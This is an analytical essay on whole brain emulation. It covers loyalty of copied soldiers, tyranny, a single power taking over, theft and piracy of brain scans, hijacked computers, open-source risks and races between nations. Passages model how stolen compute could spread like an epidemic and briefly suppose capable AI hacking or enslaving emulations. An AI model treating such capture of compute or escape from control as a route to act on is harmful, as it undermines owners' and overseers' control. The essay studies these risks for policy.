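The copies might also refuse. If one soldier won't fire on a crowd, officers can often find another who will. But if every soldier started the day from the same saved state, all of them might refuse at once, without organising a mutiny. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working because it no longer saw the value of its project. A ruler who didn't care about the ethics could return the soldiers to the morning's state, with no memory of refusing, and give the order again with a different explanation. Their refusal would protect the crowd only if they refused every time, whatever explanation they were given, or if restarting them took longer than the ruler had.

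Moral objections could also come from outside, and Salamon and Shulman concede that these might prevent anyone from testing people repeatedly and fitting them into tightly controlled roles. An elected government would probably face such objections before it built the force, when courts and voters could still stop it. The objections would restrain a dictator less, so relying on them might leave this method mainly to the governments most likely to abuse it.

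The greatest weakness may be that only a few people control the saved state from which the soldiers are copied. Shulman's method can preserve the original loyalties of a million soldiers, but not those of the officials who choose that state. If one official replaced it with a state loyal to himself, the routine deletion and replacement of soldiers would change the whole army's allegiance within a week. A conventional plotter, by contrast, has to win over many officers, any of whom might report him.

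### A lasting constitution or a lasting tyranny

Shulman warns that such a force could serve a permanent tyranny as well as a liberal constitution, and cites *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008). Caplan writes that brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power. In his account, they used most of it to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with emulations could copy people who were already willing, so he might kill far fewer people than Stalin did and be harder to remove.

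In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan says that a totalitarian government's survival depends on succession, because the next leaders may not share the founders' convictions. While freer countries exist, he argues, a government that shields its future leaders from foreign ideas will fall dangerously far behind those countries. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any political move towards world government.

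A singleton based on emulation could combine the two dangers. With no free countries left to compete with, it would lose little by isolating its future leaders. A ruler could also avoid succession altogether by having himself scanned, since an emulation wouldn't die of old age and operators could restore it from a backup. That would remove the cause of many succession crises, but several copies of an ambitious man might each want to be in charge. If he ran only one copy, he would depend on whoever controlled its computer, and they might not obey him.

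Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, in a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008). The figure covers every technology and route to such a government, and he acknowledges that it involves guesswork. He also warns that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily prepare the way for this one. That warning applies to a singleton set up to control copying, because it would need the power to inspect every computer capable of running an emulation, which would also help a tyrant find his opponents.

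A democracy could use Shulman's method to protect itself. It could order thousands of copies of a candidate to arrest the opposition, and recruit the candidate only if every copy refused. Police copied from that person would obstruct any president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election. But a liberal constitution also has to let people change the law and the way courts interpret it. Copies that had learned to defend the constitution as people understood it in one year might resist a legitimate amendment. If elected officials could replace the saved state from which the police are copied to keep up with the law, a would-be dictator who won an election could replace it too.

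Democracies could reduce the risk by requiring the legislature, the courts and the government to agree before anyone changed the saved state. This would make sudden seizures of power harder, but it would also slow necessary changes. The method suits tyranny somewhat better than democracy, because a tyrant just wants the force to obey him and never wants that to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related point about world government, whose constitution might last for an extremely long time with no competing states and with AI to help enforce it. Any mistake in it would be very hard to correct.

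### When one power could act in time

A single power would have to act before its rivals could run large numbers of emulations in order to control copying. Its chances depend on how cheap the hardware is when emulation first works, how long its lead lasts, and whether its work stays secret.

| Hardware at the start | Lead | Secret | Could one power act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (overshoot of 1,000 or more) | Several years | Holds | Plausibly, if it already owns many computers |
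| Cheap | A few months | Holds | Only if hacking or new software is enough |
| Cheap | Any | Leaks early | Very unlikely, unless it controls most of the world's computers |
| Expensive ($1 billion per emulation) | Several years | Holds or leaks | Only by ordinary military or economic power |

A single power would have its best chance if hardware were cheap, because it could run thousands of fast emulated researchers at first and staff a large police force later. But a leak would also do the most damage then, because anyone who stole a saved state could start copying it on ordinary machines. If hardware were expensive, a theft would matter less because few thieves could run the file, but the leader would have only a handful of slow emulations. If prices fell at the earlier rate, the leader would have to wait about 20 years for copies to cost a million dollars each, and none of the leads in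 Bostrom's list lasted much longer than five years.

A leader could use those 20 years to gain control of chip production or negotiate with the other producers. An existing great power or alliance might succeed, but it would do so because of the armies, money and factories it had before emulation.

Hardware is more likely to be cheap than expensive at the start, because computing power will probably not be the last obstacle. If scanning is the last obstacle, rivals who saw the leader's scanning factory would probably start their own, which would shorten the lead, although the leader could still guard the finished scan. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the decisive discovery might be short enough for one researcher to memorize and take elsewhere, and rivals who already had stored scans could use it immediately.

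A takeover in time is therefore possible but would require unusual circumstances. The leader would have to already own a large share of the world's computers, make a discovery that others couldn't quickly repeat, and keep both the method and the saved states secret until it had disarmed its rivals. It would also have to be willing to use or threaten force, unlike the United States in the 1940s.

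## How theft, hidden computers and open software weaken rules on copying

A government that had disarmed every foreign rival still wouldn't know what was running on a computer in somebody's basement. Anyone who wanted to sell the work of illegal copies would need a scan or saved state, software to run it, a computer, electricity and customers. To copy someone who hadn't been scanned, they would also need a scanner. A government could try to control any of these.

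### Where a government could control copying

The entries in this table are judgments, because no emulation industry exists yet and nobody can count its members.

| Control point | Who would hold it | How visible it is | What one leak does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | A few large projects at first | Very visible while a scan takes thousands of microscopes | A stolen design still leaves years of building |
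| Stored scans and saved states | The project, its backup sites and perhaps its customers | Almost invisible | Thieves can make copies indefinitely |
| Emulation software | Every laboratory and operator, or everyone if somebody publishes it | Almost invisible | Every stolen scan becomes usable |
| Computers | Large firms and states at first, millions of people if prices fall | Large sites are visible, single machines aren't | A thief can run a few copies until the owner notices |
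| Electricity | Power companies and owners of generators | Meters show how much, but not what for | An unmetered supply can power one site |
| Buyers of labour | Possibly every firm and household | Payments are visible, but the worker may not be | One dishonest buyer can employ some illegal copies |

Scanners would be the easiest to control as long as a human scan takes thousands of microscopes, but that may change. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome argued that a project could scan a brain, including every synapse, within a year for less than $100 million. That is a fortieth of what the 2026 memo allows for microscopes alone, and nobody has yet scanned even a whole mouse brain in such detail, so his figure is very optimistic. If he were right, many universities and companies could afford to scan people.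 Controlling scanners also only limits how many different people become emulations, and can't stop anyone from making a billion copies of a person whose scan already exists.

Stored scans would be much harder to watch. A careful laboratory would keep backups in several buildings, and an employer that ran copies on its own computers would also have the file.

Software may be even harder to control, because much of it will probably be public before it works on a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A security service could follow that many people, but they publish their work. Zanichelli and colleagues put the data behind their report in a public repository, and Eon Systems built its virtual fly largely from models that other groups had released.

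Computers are a more promising target for regulation while emulation is expensive, because inspectors, perhaps working under a treaty, could visit the few data centres able to run an emulation. If the hardware cost $1,000, it could be in millions of homes, which would be too many to inspect.

If Sandberg's energy estimates are right, electricity use would make early emulations easier to detect than later ones. A hundred copies drawing one megawatt each would need as much electricity as a large data centre, and their owner would have to get rid of the heat. Hanson told Gizmodo to picture emulations living in a few tall, hot cities full of computers, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume.

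But power use might eventually fall sharply. In his 1994 article in Extropy, he calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running 260 times faster than a human one on about 16 watts, using tiny mechanical computers that engineers had designed but not built. A thousand of these would draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric kettles, so their power use would not give them away.

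As a last resort, regulators could look for illegal copies where their labour is sold. A contract drafted by an illegal copy reads like one drafted by a licensed copy, so the client may not know which kind did the work. Tax inspectors could still find a firm that bills for the work of 10,000 lawyers but has licences for only 50 copies. This would limit illegal copying for profit, but it wouldn't affect an owner who used copies for his own research or as soldiers.

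### Why nobody can recall a leaked scan

A thief can steal a brain scan by copying it, so the owner still has the original and may never learn of the theft. If police recover the stolen copy, they can't tell whether the thief made others, so the thief may still have the scan.

A thief who can't afford to run a stolen scan can wait for cheaper hardware. If hardware prices halve every two years, a scan that needs a $32 million computer when it is stolen will run on a $1 million computer ten years later and on a $1,000 computer after about 30 years. The file won't deteriorate in that time, although the skills of the person in it may go out of date. So a laboratory would have to keep a scan secret for decades, long after the employees who first guarded it had left.

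A ban on possessing an unlicensed scan would still be useful before a leak. It would deter honest companies from buying one, and police could seize a file without proving that anyone had used it. After a leak, a government could do more by controlling who runs emulations. Inspectors would look for computers instead of disks, because a stored file does nothing and gives off no heat, while a running emulation uses memory and power for as long as it works, and somebody usually has to pay for its output.

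They might also require every large computer to shut down when it receives a secret code. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discussed such codes for armed drones in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*. The system could require several officials to enter their keys together, so that no official could misuse it alone. But thieves might steal the keys, and a drone's operator could block the signal by wrapping part of the drone in aluminium foil. The owner of a hidden computer could unplug its network cable.

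### How the chance of a leak grows

If N people or organisations each hold a scan, and each independently has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 100 holders and a 1 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The rates are invented, but the table shows how quickly the risk grows.

| Number of holders | Each has a 1% yearly chance of a leak | Each has a 0.1% yearly chance |
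|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Time has the same effect as extra holders. Ten holders, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk, also have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak within ten years. To keep the combined yearly risk below 5 per cent with 100 holders, each would need to reduce its own yearly risk to about 0.05 per cent, or one leak in 2,000 years.

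The formula assumes that holders' failures are independent, which is doubtful if they all buy the same security system. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, Eckersley notes that a system everyone uses can be very hard to break into if enough money is spent protecting it, but that one successful attack compromises every user. He considers it an open question whether using a variety of systems is safer.

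For emulation, whether companies should share one system depends on whether they hold the same scan. If 100 companies do, one leak is enough to let everyone copy it, so they would do better to share a single system with a 1 per cent yearly risk of total failure than to run 100 separate systems with the same risk each. If they hold scans of 100 different people, an average of one scan a year would be stolen under either arrangement. The shared system would produce fewer leaks, but a single attack could release all 100 scans at once.

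### How long it would take to steal one

A thief would need about 93 days to send a one-petabyte (1,000-terabyte) file over a connection of one gigabit per second. At 100 gigabits per second, he would need about 22 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for the earlier estimates of file size, on the assumption that a saved state is about as large as the memory the running emulation uses. The range for the raw images comes from different versions of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

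| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model on Schons's figures | 86 terabytes | 8 days | 2 hours |
| Human-scale model, Zanichelli and colleagues | 1 to 3 petabytes | 93 to 278 days | 22 to 67 hours |
| Largest model on Schons's figures | 8.6 petabytes | 2.2 years | 8 days |
| Raw images | 1 to 2.8 zettabytes | 250,000 to 710,000 years | 2,500 to 7,100 years |

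An operator can make a finished model much harder to steal over a network by limiting total outgoing traffic to, say, one megabit per second. At that speed, sending a one-petabyte model would take more than 250 years. An emulated lawyer could still send her contracts, because they are tiny files.

This protection fails if someone carries the file out. One petabyte fits on 34 disks of 30 terabytes each, which together weigh about 25 kilograms. An employee could take them home a few at a time.

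It also fails once copies routinely move between buildings. Hanson expects emulations to travel long distances over ordinary communication lines. A business that sends saved states to customers every day needs fast connections, and one more transfer might attract little attention. Later thefts from the same family of copies could also be smaller. If thieves already had the original scan and a year of training had changed 1 per cent of the file, they would need only the changed 10 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could send in 22 hours.

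### Whether owners can keep control of their computers

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if the owners of computers can in practice decide what their machines run, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if others can easily steal the computing time.

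Computing time is already worth stealing, but emulation would make it much more valuable. Eckersley explained in a May 2015 conversation that a billionaire who founds an organisation today still needs good managers for it to succeed. An emulation could spend its money on running copies of itself, so a thousand times the resources might let it do a thousand times as much.

Stolen computers could thus provide the workers who steal the next ones. Let c be the number of computers that a copy running on a stolen machine can capture each month, and d the number of months before that machine's owner takes it back. Before it loses its own computer, each copy captures

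R = c × d

further computers. If c is 0.5 and d is 3, R is 1.5, and ten rounds of theft turn one stolen computer into about 58. If owners recover their machines after one month, R is 0.5 and the thefts die out. This is the arithmetic of an epidemic, and these numbers are again only an illustration. They show that owners don't need perfect security to keep control, as long as they notice thefts quickly enough to keep R below 1.

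Theft would also weaken a legal limit on copies, because thieves could undercut licensed operators. A licensed operator has to pay for hardware, say $1,000 a year for each copy. A thief pays nothing for the computer, so he makes a profit even if the copy earns very little.

Emulation could lead one state to attack another first. Eckersley warned that groups who fear one another may have reason to strike before their competitors do, and that such attacks may escalate unexpectedly. If computers are easy to capture, a country with many of them can't rely on them for safety, because an enemy might run its own copies on them. A country that took all its computers offline would be safer but would lose much of the benefit of emulated workers.

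Past experience with stolen computing time is not encouraging. Criminals have long assembled botnets, networks of computers that they control without the owners' knowledge. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010) describes botnets of tens of thousands of machines, and sometimes millions, that are difficult to observe and track. By 2014 criminals had found a simple way to profit from stolen computing time by using it to produce Bitcoin, as *Botcoin* (2014) documents. Kursawe and Katzenbeisser concluded in *Computing Under Occupation* that defenders might have to accept that they had lost the security war for now. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, governments haven't made stopping botnets a priority, except those used for significant fraud or wiretapping.

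But a botnet of home computers would be poorly suited to running an emulation. It could have enough memory, since about 62,500 machines lending 16 gigabytes each could hold a one-petabyte model, and known botnets are much larger than that. But the parts of a brain constantly exchange signals, unlike the separate tasks in Bitcoin production, and distance between the machines would slow those exchanges. If the machines had to exchange signals for every simulated millisecond, and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the emulation would run at a fiftieth of human speed. Thieves would need time on a data centre's closely connected chips, but its owner monitors their use and pays for their electricity. Thieves could also sell their Bitcoin and rent a data centre under a false name, a familiar kind of fraud that checks on customers might catch.

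Data centres have weaknesses too. In his conversation of August 2015, Eckersley sided with the researchers who think computer hardware can't be made truly secure until engineers rebuild it from the ground up. Computers contain smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has thoroughly re-engineered these to withstand modern attacks. An attacker can also learn secrets by measuring how long a processor takes over a task, how much power it uses or what radio signals it gives off. Cloud companies usually encrypt data in transit but decrypt it for processing, for convenience, so whoever controlled the server could read the mind running on it. Chip makers now sell processors that keep data in memory encrypted during processing, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection.

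One of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction forum, thinks things could be even worse if capable AI came first, because it could probably hack or enslave emulations easily. Defenders could use the same AI to find and repair flaws, so it isn't clear who would gain. That may depend on how quickly owners install the repairs.

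### Whether to publish the software

Eckersley and Sandberg think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They find some arguments that the computers can be secure, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

One argument for openness is that it spreads power. Eckersley feared that AI development inside large companies might concentrate power in a small group, and the same could happen with emulation. If many groups can run emulations from the start, no group has years as the only one able to do so. Outside experts can also check published code for flaws, including changes that would secretly make an emulation obey its operator.

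If computers were insecure, publishing the emulation software would help thieves. They would already have the program, so they could use any scan they stole and run a copy on any computer they captured. Governments would permanently lose the option of controlling copying through the software.

Eckersley's view a year later that secure systems would need new hardware makes the recommendation harder to accept. The two are consistent, since engineers may yet be able to build secure computers, but the case for publishing then depends on their doing so. According to Foresight Institute's account of the 2023 workshop, Sandberg urged researchers to think about ethics and security early in development. Eckersley similarly wanted security researchers to work out what hardware the most important AI systems would use, so that they could secure it in advance.

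A laboratory could publish the software that runs emulations but keep the brain scans secret. Experts could then inspect the code, while thieves would still need a scan to run an emulation. This compromise would last only until one usable scan became public. Someone might leak one. A volunteer might also choose to publish his own, as some people have done with their genomes, and a law against theft wouldn't prevent him from doing so.

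It is also easier to publish code later than to take it back once it is public. A developer who is unsure about computer security can first show the code to several independent experts, then release it when the hardware has improved. But while the developer waits, the few people with access have an advantage, and they may find reasons to keep it.

### Earlier attempts to control software

To stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, the United States classed most encryption software as a munition until 1996 and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him, but even a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

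People could get around the controls even with printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version, turned it back into a working program and distributed it.

Large companies mostly obeyed the US rules on exporting encryption because they had more to lose. Many sold foreign customers a version of their software with 40-bit keys, which were short enough for an attacker to find by trying every possibility. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days using spare time on his colleagues' computers. By the time the United States relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000, they had delayed the use of encryption in ordinary products for years but had not kept it from anyone who really wanted it.

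A ban on emulation might have similarly mixed results. After a leak, a government might still keep illegal copies out of well-known firms, which would limit the effect on wages. It would have much less influence over the users it would fear most, criminal groups and foreign armies.

AI models are more like emulations, because they are large files that need expensive hardware. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of the most powerful AI models. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and limited exports of the chips needed to run such models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The limits on chips fit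 what the encryption controls had shown, because a government can still restrict chips after a file has got out.

Early emulations would be easier to contain than encryption software was, mainly because of the hardware they need. The encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any home computer. A one-petabyte emulation would fill about 700 million floppy disks and, on present estimates, need a computer costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so a leak would at first help only states and large companies. As computer prices fell, emulation would become as hard to contain as encryption was.

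### Pirated people

Unlike other software, an emulation can also object to being stolen. Sandberg warned at a 2013 conference that people might pirate digital minds as they do films, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* Film piracy deprives a studio of sales, but the main victim of pirating an emulation would be the copy, which would remember an ordinary life and wake up as somebody's property.

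Hanson wrote in Extropy in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illegal copies tortured into working as slaves in "various hidden corners". Torture would leave no physical evidence on a mind made of software. Hanson therefore expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in or the owner commands it. Without strong encryption, emulations might refuse to travel as data, because anyone who intercepted the transmission could keep a copy.

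A self-destructing skull is useful only to an emulation with a backup, but thieves could steal the backup too. An emulation that stored backups at five sites, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of having at least one stolen each year. Adding more backups would reduce its risk of dying but increase the risk that someone would steal a copy and enslave it.

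Pirated workers would also be a risk to the pirate. A stolen lawyer might refuse to work, make deliberate mistakes or hide a call for help in a contract. If a pirate ran 1,000 copies, each completing ten tasks a day, and each task gave a copy one chance in 10,000 of getting a message out, the chance of at least one message getting out would be 63 per cent a day. The pirate could check all the work, but checking costs money. He could also delete each copy after a short job and start the next from the same saved state, inside a simulated office where nothing seems wrong. A copy that thinks it is at its usual job has no reason to call for help. It might still become suspicious, and the pirate's customers might recognise the style of someone who had never agreed to work for them.

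None of this helps against copies who want to exist. A criminal could scan himself, or an emulation could secretly make more copies of herself than her licence allowed and pay them fairly. Neither the original nor the copies would have a reason to report it. Governments would probably find it easier to stop slavery than to enforce a limit on willing copies, although the limit is what would keep wages up.

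Hanson thought that secret copying might continue even under a world government, perhaps hidden by encryption. Encryption would hide a stored scan very well, because an encrypted file looks like random data and an inspector learns only its size. It would hide a running emulation less well, because on most computers the processor has to decrypt what it works on, so an inspector who reached the machine in time might find the emulation in its memory. Eckersley thinks computers that keep everything encrypted are technically feasible, but says that in practice nobody builds them because they are less convenient to work with. Even such a machine would use power and give off heat, which an inspector might detect.

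A government could find hidden copies more easily if it banned strong encryption or demanded a key to every encrypted file, but so could anyone who stole its keys. Law-abiding emulations need the same encryption to protect themselves, so weakening it to catch illegal copying would expose them to piracy, the worst form of such copying.

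## Why one country's limits are undercut by its rivals

Even if a government found every hidden copy on its territory and could limit copying as strictly as it liked, other countries would still be free to copy. If their economies grew faster as a result, they would eventually become richer and better armed, and the government might have to choose between its limits and its independence. Bostrom concluded in a 2004 paper that "only a singleton could control evolution".

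### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom wants to protect what he calls "eudaemonic" agents, conscious beings who still enjoy friendship, art and play for their own sake. Competition within one economy may squeeze them out, and a government could write its laws to favour them. He argues that no country could keep doing this while it had rivals:

1. A local power can shape selection within its own borders.
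2. Limits that protect valued ways of life reduce its output.
3. Powers without such limits grow faster.
4. Selection then acts between powers. Those that keep their limits become marginal or disappear, unless they abandon the limits first.
5. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it alone can control selection in the long run.

The argument doesn't apply to limits that happen to maximise output, since a country could keep those without falling behind. Bostrom thinks the pressure to drop other limits could come early, because a government that expected to fall behind might drop them while it was still as strong as its neighbours.

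Shulman applies similar reasoning to economies that might double within weeks. A country that allowed superorganisms, whose members accept deletion, could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might repeal their restrictions to keep up, absorb the leader's values as its influence spread, or lose a war to it. With a large enough lead, the leader could disarm the others. Shulman therefore doubts that national regulation alone could stop superorganisms from becoming dominant.

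If Hanson is right that a national ban only delays emulation until another country develops it, the country with the ban would then have to compete without emulations of its own.

### How much depends on the speed of growth

Take two economies of equal size. One allows free copying and doubles every four weeks, while the other limits copying and doubles every five. After t weeks, the free-copying economy is larger by a factor of

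2^(t/4 − t/5) = 2^(t/20)

After 52 weeks this is 2^2.6, or about six. The table compares this with two slower pairs of economies.

| Free copying | Limited copying | Limited economy's share of their joint output after one year | Time until the gap is sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 weeks | Doubles every 5 weeks | 14% | 1 year |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every 15 months | 47% | 13 years |
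| Grows 4% a year | Grows 3% a year | 49.8% | 187 years |

The limits in the last row cut the growth rate by a quarter, compared with a fifth in the other two. The rows differ mainly in the time available to respond. A country with 187 years could revise its limits many times, and its rival might adopt similar ones, while a country with one year might not pass a single law.

The argument therefore depends heavily on growth far faster than any country has achieved, and Caplan and others doubt this will happen. The middle row may be a better guide than the first. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay about AI, estimates that the world's machines and buildings would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. If emulations had the same effect, governments would have about a decade to respond.

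A complete ban would sacrifice more economic growth than any other limit. If two economies started at the same size, and the one with the ban kept growing at 4 per cent a year while its rival doubled every four weeks, the rival would be nearly 8,000 times larger after one year.

### Which limits slow growth

A limit can reduce a country's output without slowing its growth. If two economies had the same output and growth rate, and a limit cut one's output by a fifth once without changing its growth rate, their shares of joint output would stay at 44 and 56 per cent.

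Shulman's examples include both a one-time loss and a growing one. Employers could start every short job with a fresh copy of a rested worker and delete the copy afterwards. This would multiply output once, so a country that banned it would forgo only that one gain. Experimenting on thousands of copies to improve their training would keep raising output, and a country that banned it would fall further behind each year. This suggests that protecting workers from deletion after each job would put a country at less of a disadvantage than banning experiments on minds.

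However, a loss of output can also slow growth. Suppose that an economy grows by reinvesting part of its output in more computers. Then

growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of equipment

If a limit cuts output per dollar by a fifth, the growth rate also falls by a fifth, so an economy that doubled every four weeks would take five. A country that had been reinvesting 60 per cent of its output could restore its growth by reinvesting 75 per cent, but its people would consume half as much as before.

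Growth might also speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought describes how output could pay for more artificial workers, who would produce more output and so pay for still more workers. In its simplest model, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. An economy that starts out larger also grows faster. If limits leave one country with 80 per cent of its rival's output at the start, its share of the joint total falls from 44 per cent to 40 per cent by the time the rival has doubled. The share is 22 per cent when the rival has grown tenfold, and less than 4 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold. Under this model, even a single early loss would eventually be decisive. Most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought acknowledges, and the model leaves out trade.

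A country might avoid the handicap by competing first and enjoying itself later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). Under what he calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", people with good values can gain power in the same ways as anyone else and differ only in what they do with it. A country that wanted long holidays, for instance, could work as hard as its rivals until the race was over and take the holidays then.

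This would not work for limits on how workers are made or treated. If a government thinks it wrong to delete unwilling emulations, it can't delete them now and make amends afterwards. Carlsmith gives similar reasons why the assumption may fail: some people refuse to lie or steal, the most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering, and people who care about biological humans must spend resources protecting them.

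If Hanson's case for rest and decent treatment is right, countries could require both without losing output. There is only limited evidence that free societies would keep outperforming dictatorships once emulations do the work. Carlsmith warns that the record spans about a century and covers few of the possible political systems. It also comes entirely from economies that had to rely on human workers.

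### Trade and copied inventions

A country with limits wouldn't have to rely on its own output. Forethought points out that countries that trade extensively grow as a bloc. It puts the United States at about 25 per cent of world output, so the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it, even if growth favoured larger economies. By the same reasoning, a country that allowed unrestricted copying might fall behind a larger group of countries that limited copying and traded with one another, unless the limits slowed the group's growth more than its size increased it.

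Even the fastest-growing country would need things it couldn't make. Many countries carry out essential steps in making computer chips, and replacing them all would take time and money. A country that limited copying but made vital machines could charge more for them as demand grew. Its citizens could also buy shares in foreign firms that ran emulations, so their incomes would grow at the foreign rate. But the foreign government could tax or confiscate those shares. Forethought also thinks a determined leading country might accept a few weeks of slower growth to become independent of its suppliers.

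Copying other countries' inventions is usually easier than making new ones. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. A country that banned experiments on emulations could still use training methods that others had discovered through such experiments, although its citizens might object to profiting from them.

Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. To keep its inventions at home, the leading country would have to stop its companies from selling to foreign customers, which would make it poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the country could probably still outgrow the others, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

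A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI systems have replaced every human who knows them, because no employee could leak them and no human spy could get inside the company. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The argument about secrecy is less convincing for emulations, who could be bribed or have a change of heart, as people do. But Shulman expects superorganisms to be good at protecting their discoveries from piracy, because their members share the same aims.

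Knowledge would also be only part of the leader's advantage. If most of the leader's growth came from running billions of copies, a country that refused to run them would lack those workers even if it could read every foreign research paper.

### War and the willingness to accept losses

Shulman gives an example of how competition between countries could turn violent. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and a surprise attack by either would destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. That risk would strongly deter people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism would consider losing 90 per cent of its members no worse than its usual deletions. It would replace them as it built new hardware, using what it had captured.

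Fast growth would further reduce the lasting harm of such an attack to the attacker. If the war also destroyed nine-tenths of the attacker's economy, regaining its old size would take about 13 weeks if the economy doubled every four weeks, compared with 59 years at 4 per cent annual growth.

The example assumes that retaliation kills exactly 90 per cent. A defender that knew what kind of enemy it faced could try to destroy every computer holding the enemy's saved states. A real chance of losing all of them should deter even a superorganism, because nobody would be left to pursue its aims. Those aims might also be peaceful. Self-concerned emulations could keep backups too, so biological humans would have the most to fear from such a war.

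Hanson doubts that emulation has any clear military consequences beyond the general dangers of rapid change. He agrees that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, and that their commanders would lose only bodies and computers, not experience or skill. But he regards this as cheap labour applied to war, and he thinks we can infer little from that about whether attack is cheaper than defence, or how fast a country could arm relative to economic growth.

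He is right that a willingness to die doesn't make an attack succeed. Shulman assumes that the first strike works, and if defence took far fewer resources than attack, an army of fearless copies could still lose. But when both sides could destroy each other, peace depends on what each is prepared to lose, and Shulman has found a real difference there.

If the attacker kept growing faster, a strong defence might only delay defeat. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the one with limits can resist until its rival's economy is a certain number of times larger. The table shows how long the country with limits would be safe at the growth rates used earlier.

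| Rival must be larger by | Doubling every 4 and 5 weeks | Doubling every 12 and 15 months | Growing 4% and 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32 weeks | 8 years | 114 years |
| 100 times | 2.6 years | 33 years | 477 years |
| 1 million times | 7.7 years | 100 years | 1,430 years |

Nuclear weapons have given some countries a very strong defence. North Korea's small arsenal helps it deter the United States, whose economy is hundreds of times larger. But a deterrent works only until somebody finds a way to disable it, and the country with the most emulated researchers would probably find one first.

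### Shrinking without dying out

A country can fall behind without disappearing. Bostrom separates two meanings of being outcompeted. In one, the eudaemonic agents lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. In the other, they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

These outcomes are very different for the people concerned. In the first example, the economy with limits falls from 50 to 14 per cent of the joint total in a year, but its output grows about 1,350-fold. If copying has increased its population much less than that, its citizens are much richer than before. Bostrom would still call the result a disaster if the decline continued, because the faster-growing population would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That matters to anyone who cares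 about the future as a whole, but a government that aimed only to protect its own citizens could accept a smaller share.

It could do so only if its rivals respected its property, and Bostrom doubts they would in the long run. Even secure property rights wouldn't protect resources nobody yet owned. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought warns that a country with a temporary lead could make that lead permanent by taking control of the rest.

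Very fast growth would soon have to stop until somebody could use energy from space. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity now uses. At today's efficiency, 13 doublings of the world economy would need nearly all of that sunlight, and an economy that doubled every four weeks would double 13 times in a year. If the leader stopped growing at that point, the country with limits could close a sixfold gap in another 13 weeks, provided it still controlled its own land and sunlight. So a race confined to the Earth might leave no lasting gap, unless the leader used its brief advantage to conquer its rival or reach space first.

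People disagree about how much would be lost beyond the Earth if nobody checked what Carlsmith calls "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that we would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average, but wanted serious precautions if defence in space turned out to be weak.

Bostrom also concedes that less efficient agents might survive a general war because, unlike plants competing for light, they can make alliances. He expects coalitions to include both eudaemonic and other agents, and to bid for the support of anyone still uncommitted. Advanced minds might also be able to prove that they had bound themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting their partners scan them. Eudaemonic members of the winning side would then be safe, because their allies could never turn against them.

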